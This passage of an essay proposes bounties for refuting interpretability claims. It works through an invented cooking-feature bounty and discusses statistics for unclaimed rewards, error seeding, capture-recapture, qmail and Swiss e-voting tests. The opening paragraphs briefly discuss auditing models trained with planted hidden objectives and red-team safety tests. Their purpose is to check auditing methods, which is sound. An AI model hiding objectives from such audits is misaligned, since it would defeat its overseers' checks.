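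Organizers can make it less useful to tune methods to the practice models by planting facts in several ways and leaving at least one of those ways out of practice. They should still test methods on natural facts that they can measure independently, as in the AIMO challenge. Results on practice data can also mislead entrants. The method that looked best in Ishraq and colleagues' own tests got only 4 of the 14 hidden small-model cases right, while one that had failed those tests got 10.

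A bounty could also let finders plant the answers. If a developer claimed that its auditing method detects at least 80% of hidden objectives of a stated kind, a finder could train 20 models, each with one such objective, publish a hash of each objective and hand over the models. If the claim were true, the method would find ten or fewer of the objectives only about 0.3% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence against the claim. The judge would have to draw the objectives at random from an agreed list, because otherwise the finder would plant only those the method was worst at finding.

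## A worked bounty, and what it shows if nobody collects

This example combines the rules proposed so far in one small bounty. Its feature, figures and reports are invented. The sponsor has trained a sparse autoencoder on the open model Gemma 2 2B and believes feature 4,182 represents cooking. Anyone can download the model and run it on a good home computer. Nobody needs to keep a method secret, because knowing how to fool a cooking detector is harmless.

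### The claim and the terms

The sponsor publishes this claim:

> Feature 4,182 detects English passages about cooking with precision and recall both at least 90%. Removing it reduces the share of the model's continuations about cooking by at least 20 percentage points. This reduction is at least 15 points larger than the average reduction from removing random directions.

Precision is the share of passages triggering the feature that are about cooking. Recall is the share of cooking passages that trigger it. The passages are 100 words long and sampled at random from a named public collection. A passage is about cooking if it explains how to prepare food or describes someone doing so, which rules out restaurant reviews. The sponsor also states the activation level above which a passage counts as triggering the feature. Without these definitions, the sponsor and a finder could both measure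 recall correctly for the same feature and get different results.

To test removal, the judge takes cooking passages on which the feature fires, gives the model the first half of each and lets it write the rest. The judge then does the same with the feature's contribution subtracted:

x′ = x − z·d.

As before, x is the activation, z is the feature's strength and d is its direction. For the comparison, the judge replaces d with a random direction of the same length and averages the results over 100 such directions. Partly random autoencoders would be a tougher comparison because they have scored well in tests, but finders would have to train them.

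| Part of the claim | Result that refutes it in the judge's own test | What the finder sends | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of at least 90% | 85% or lower on 400 fresh cooking passages | A script and at least 200 randomly drawn cooking passages, labelled before running the feature | $4,000, plus $200 for each point below 85%, up to $8,000 |
| Precision of at least 90% | 85% or lower on 400 fresh passages that trigger the feature | A script and at least 200 such passages, with labels | The same |
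| Removal reduces cooking by at least 20 points | A reduction of 10 points or less on 400 fresh openings | A script that runs the model with and without the feature | $6,000 |
| The reduction is at least 15 points larger than for random directions | A difference of 5 points or less | The same script, with the random directions used | $6,000 |
| None: a true and useful finding outside the claim | Not applicable | Enough detail to reproduce it | $250 for the first of each kind, up to ten kinds |

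The judge's thresholds are looser than the claim, to allow for chance. If recall were exactly 90%, a sample of 400 would show recall of 85% or lower only about once in a thousand tests. But a feature with a true recall of 85% would still pass about half the time.

The rewards follow from the entry condition. Suppose checking recall costs a finder $1,200 in time and computing. The finder sees a 30% chance that the claim fails and an 85% chance of acceptance, and expects to keep 80% of the reward after sharing. The reward then has to be about $5,900 to cover that cost.

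After the first valid report on any part of the claim, the sponsor says nothing for 14 days. Everyone who reports a failure of the same part in that time, using their own sample and code, gets an equal share of the reward. The silence makes copying harder, and identity checks stop one person from collecting several shares.

A university department with no stake in the result runs the bounty and holds the reward money. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) recommended this kind of escrow because a sponsor might otherwise stop paying once it lost interest. The department hires one reviewer to make the first decision on each report. An interpretability researcher, a statistician and someone who has run a software bounty hear appeals. All four earn fixed fees and don't see finders' names.

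Finders may publish 30 days after sending a full report, or as soon as the reviewer rejects it. The terms cannot change during the 90 days the bounty is open. The budget allows for 40 reports and five appeals, with work paid at $75 an hour.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Main rewards, if every part fails as badly as possible | $28,000 |
| Ten payments for findings outside the claim | $2,500 |
| First review, three hours for each of 40 reports | $9,000 |
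| Appeals, ten hours for each of three people on five reports | $11,250 |
| Labelling fresh passages, and computing | $4,000 |
| Running the bounty, 60 hours | $4,500 |
| **Total** | **$59,250** |

Judging, including the fresh labels, accounts for $24,250 of this. If nobody earns a main reward, the sponsor gets $28,000 back but may still have spent $31,250.

### Three reports

One finder sends a paragraph about baking sourdough that doesn't trigger the feature. The reviewer confirms this in a few minutes and pays nothing, because the claim allows the feature to miss one cooking passage in ten. The reviewer replies that a report on recall needs at least 200 passages.

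Another finder suspects that the feature responds to recipes rather than to cooking in general. She draws passages at random and labels them before running the feature, which fires on 168 of the 240 cooking passages (70%). Most of the misses come from novels and memoirs. The reviewer repeats the test on 400 new cooking passages, and the feature fires on 288 (72%). It misses 112, when it would have missed about 40 if the claim were true.

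The reward for a recall of 72% is $6,600. Nine days after her report, someone else sends the same finding with a separate sample, so each receives $3,300. The sponsor withdraws the claim about cooking and can publish a narrower one about recipes once it remeasures the feature. The rewards for the other parts stay open.

Someone else shows that the feature rarely fires on French passages about cooking. The claim covers only English, so this doesn't refute it. But a user could easily assume that a cooking feature works in any language, so the finder gets $250. The sponsor adds a warning to the claim and considers including French next time.

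### If no one claims the reward

Now suppose that the 90 days pass and nobody refutes any part of the claim. Let p be the chance, before the bounty opened, that the claim had a flaw. Let d be the chance that, if there was one, somebody would have found it, reported it and persuaded the judge. Assuming that the judge never accepts a false refutation, the chance that a flaw remains is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

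If p is 50% and d is 20%, the chance of a flaw falls only to 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%, if nobody collects. If d is 80%, it falls to 0.1 / 0.6, or 17%. Getting it down to about 5% would take a d of 95%. The result also depends on p. If p is 90% and d is 80%, the chance of a flaw is still 64% after the search.

Judging d by the searchers' skill alone overestimates it, because some who find a flaw may not report it. If searchers would find a flaw 80% of the time, but would keep it for a paper or a better offer in half of those cases, d is 40% and the chance of a flaw falls only to 38%. Small flaws are also harder to prove than large ones. If the cooking feature's true recall were 87% and somebody reported it, the original claim would still pass the judge's test almost nine times in ten, so an unclaimed reward is almost no evidence against a flaw that small.

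Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does similar calculations for safety tests that find nothing. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts has only a 0.5% chance of giving none on 520 independent prompts, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is 59%, so a clean result is little evidence against that rate.

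Kaur can calculate these chances because each prompt is an independent trial, but finders in a bounty choose what to try next and when to give up. As Kaur points out, an expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last, has run only one trial. A sponsor therefore can't work out d by adding up everybody's attempts and has to estimate it another way.

### Planting flaws to measure the search

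One way to judge what an unclaimed bounty shows is to see how many known flaws the same searchers find. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this for software in 1972, according to *Software Quality*. Someone inserts, say, 100 faults into a program. If the testers find 70 of them, they have probably also found about 70% of the original faults.

In the cooking bounty, the university could publish the claim alongside nine others, each about a different feature, and deliberately overstate the recall in five of those nine. It would tell finders that some claims were false but not which ones. If finders refuted four of the five, the best estimate of d would be 80%.

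Five planted claims are too few for a precise answer. The true value of d could plausibly be from 28% to 99%, which puts the chance of a flaw in the cooking claim between under 1% and 42%. If finders refuted 40 of 50 planted claims, the range for that chance would narrow to between 9% and 25%. But finders would have to earn the normal reward for each refutation, or they would try to avoid the planted claims. Forty rewards of about $6,000 each would cost about $240,000.

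Planting has a second benefit, which may justify some of this cost. Few people will test a claim that is probably true, but if they know that at least half of the ten claims on a list are false and can't tell which, all ten become worth testing.

The estimate assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested such assumptions on 17 Pascal programs written by different people to do the same job. The experimenters made 408 versions, each with one planted error. Some planted errors were very hard to find, and so were some natural ones, which is encouraging. But errors of the same type varied a lot in difficulty, and a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one.

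More recent evidence suggests planted flaws tend to be too easy to find. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 AI models to review code for computer chips. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug usually changes one visible symbol, whereas the real bugs, which came from AI-written code, sit in code that looks right throughout. A sponsor relying on the planted bugs would estimate d at 98% instead of 94% and, with a 50% prior, the chance of a remaining flaw at about 2% instead of 5%.

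The same could happen with claims. If the university says that a feature's recall is 90% when it is really 40%, almost anyone who checks will notice. To get a useful estimate, it should also plant some claims that are only slightly false, and report results for large and small errors separately.

### Overlap between independent groups

The other way needs no planted flaws. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, describe how software engineers apply this to people inspecting the same document. If one group finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

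N = n₁n₂ / m.

Suppose one group finds 20 flaws and a second finds 15, with 6 in common. The second group found 6 of the first group's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, there are 15 / 0.3 = 50 in total. Together the groups found 29 different flaws, so about 21 remain. They found 58% of the total, which is an estimate of d for a typical flaw.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses a version corrected for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, to estimate how many betting markets two search methods had missed. Here it gives 47 flaws instead of 50. With the paper's variance formula, the 95% range runs up to about 67 flaws, and at the low end the groups may already have found everything.

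The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- The groups work independently. If they share tips or use the same tools, they will find the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low.
- Each group is equally likely to find any of the flaws. Suppose there are 100 flaws, each group finds a random half of the 40 easy ones, and neither can find the other 60. They will find about 20 each, with 10 in common, and estimate a total of 40.
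- The judge matches the reports correctly. If the judge mistakes one shared flaw for two different ones, m falls from 6 to 5 and the estimate rises from 50 to 60.
- Every reported flaw is real. If three of the second group's 15 are not, and none of those is among the six shared, the estimate should be 40.

The first two assumptions often fail in practice. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam say in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that software work doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions, so the method underestimates how many faults remain. According to *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Two groups are therefore enough to explain the arithmetic, but probably too few for a reliable estimate.

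AI tools make independence harder to arrange. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested how many of 95 known software flaws ten AI models could rediscover. Four runs of the best model found 65. One run from each of the four leading models would be expected to find 68, so using different models helped only a little. All forty runs together missed 11. Teams that use different AI models may therefore still miss many of the same flaws.

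Overlap between the groups' findings can't help directly when nobody has found anything, and it doesn't suit a single claim with four parts. It would work better for a bounty on hundreds of feature labels, where the groups would find plenty of minor errors even if nobody found a serious one. To draw conclusions about serious errors from that overlap, the sponsor would have to assume they were as easy to find as minor ones.

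### Schneier's case against cracking contests

*The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (Schneier, 1998) gives three reasons why an unclaimed prize for breaking a security product doesn't prove that the product is secure. Companies that sell these products have long offered such prizes and treated the lack of a winner as proof. First, the rules are usually unfair, because contestants get less information than a real attacker would have and must break the product in one prescribed way. Second, nobody controls the search, so ten people who each spend 100 hours may all have tried the same things, or may not be competent. Third, the prizes are too small. At $125 an hour, $10,000 pays for two weeks' work, and contestants have no guarantee of winning it.

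Schneier's best example is FEAL, an encryption method from the 1980s. Its designers published an encrypted message and offered a prize to the first person who could read it. Cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly and agreed that it was badly flawed, but nobody won the prize. Schneier also imagined offering $10,000 to anyone who could steal a book from his house. If nobody did, it might be because burglars hadn't heard about the offer, or because they had got in and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to steal.

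The best reply is that an uncollected reward does show something if it is large enough. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring security by the cost to break, the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw. A company would pay a fixed reward for every new flaw and fix each one until the reports stopped. The cost to break must then be at least as high as the reward, because anyone who could find another flaw for less would have a reason to do so. Schechter pointed to rewards of up to $200,000 from the security company RSA for breaking its encryption keys. Schneier himself considered RSA's contests fair, though he thought they succeeded because researchers were already interested in the problem.

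Schechter's argument is sound only if capable people know about the reward, trust the judge and don't mind the risk of earning nothing. It also overstates the cost of finding a flaw. In the earlier example, a finder needed a reward of $33,000 to justify a search that cost $3,000. If a $30,000 reward goes unclaimed, a flaw may still take only a week of work to find. If a reward many times the cost of a search goes unclaimed for years, that is much better evidence, but it still has to be combined with an estimate of how many people looked.

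The bounty on the mail program qmail shows how much can depend on the judge. In March 1997 its author, Daniel Bernstein, offered $500 for the first verifiable security hole. In *The qmail security guarantee*, he says that the offer still stands and that nobody has found a hole. Georgi Guninski reported three flaws in 2005. Bernstein denied that they were a problem, arguing that they required giving part of qmail gigabytes of memory and that nobody did that.

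Fifteen years later, the security company Qualys found that the flaws also affected another part of qmail, which had no memory limit by default. Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) describes how the company used one of the flaws to run commands remotely on a standard installation. Bernstein replied that he ran every qmail service under a memory limit and recommended that others do the same. Qualys told Guninski that Bernstein had paid no reward because he considered this a fault in the operating system's startup scripts.

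Bernstein's ruling is defensible, since his rules excluded problems outside qmail. His program also had a far better record than its rival sendmail, where people found 14 security holes in 1996 and 1997. But users who took the unclaimed $500 to mean that their own installation was safe were wrong. An independent judge might have ruled as Bernstein did, but would have had no reputation at stake.

### Unclaimed bounties as advertising

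Schneier called most of these contests "nothing more than a publicity tool", and a bounty on a safety claim could easily become one. A developer could offer $500 for refuting a claim that takes 40 hours to test. Few qualified people would try, so d would be close to zero. The developer could then keep the $500 and announce that its claim had survived public scrutiny. Ozment invents an example in which a software company sends out press releases because its $1,018 reward has gone unclaimed for 32 days, and its sales rise dramatically.

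In early 2019, Switzerland's postal service, Swiss Post, invited the public to attack its new electronic voting system for four weeks. About 3,200 people took part and sent 173 reports. The authorities confirmed 16 of these, all minor, and nobody broke into the ballot box. But Swiss Post had also published the system's source code, and people who read it found three critical errors. Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) reported both results and announced the system's suspension.

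One of these errors undermined the mathematical proofs that are supposed to reveal whether anyone has altered the votes. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019), the error did not let anyone break into the system, but it meant that tampering could go undetected. The researchers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Vanessa Teague and Olivier Pereira were studying the code before the public test began, according to PortSwigger's *Until we can get beyond foolish publicity stunts*. "Ballot box not hacked" was therefore true of a system that didn't meet the legal requirements. The Chancellery had told the public in *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* that the test did not aim to prove the system unhackable.

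Swiss Post now tests the system every year. In July 2026, testers sent 85 reports. Swiss Post confirmed six, one of high severity, and paid about 38,000 francs. Dauner (2026), in *Hacker test passed*, gives these figures and stresses that participation was much higher than in 2025, with visits from 5,479 internet addresses, up from 2,600.

Swiss Post's *The key facts about the 2024 e-voting hacker test* (2024) reports 6,923 addresses that year, more than in 2026, but only 146 of them had launched more than 50 attacks. Addresses don't correspond exactly to people, and most visitors evidently did little. The 20 selected testers who received wider access in 2026 may have mattered more than the other 5,000 or so addresses, but readers can't tell without knowing how long those testers worked.

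### What the sponsor should publish

A sponsor that wants credit for an unclaimed bounty should publish what readers need to estimate d. For the cooking bounty, the notice could read:

Nobody refuted the claim. Of the 62 people who registered, 19 tested at least 200 passages, and they reported 410 hours of work in total. All had the full model and autoencoder, and they refuted four of the five planted claims. We rejected 33 reports: 21 gave only single examples, eight did not reproduce, and four disputed our definition of cooking.

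At $75 an hour, 410 hours is about $31,000 worth of work, and readers learn far more from that figure than from the size of the reward. The reasons for the rejections matter too. If 20 of the 33 had disputed the definition of cooking, readers might suspect that the claim had survived because of its wording. Swiss Post already publishes some of this information. Its *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025) lists 103 reports received in three months, including 84 rejected because they couldn't be reproduced or didn't identify a vulnerability and 14 still under review.

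Hours spent searching are the hardest figure to collect. People may exaggerate them, and anyone can download an open model, test it for a week and give up without telling the sponsor. The university could offer labelled passages and free computing time to people who register. This would give it a better count and a record of how much testing they did. It could also pay two or three teams a fixed fee to search for 100 hours each and write up what they tried, even if they found nothing.

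Schneier avoided the problem of an unclaimed prize in his own contest by offering $10,000 for the best criticism of Twofish, an encryption method he had helped design, regardless of how successful the attack was. If a sponsor likewise promised to pay for the best criticism of its claim, somebody would collect, and the sponsor could publish the criticism instead of advertising an unclaimed reward.
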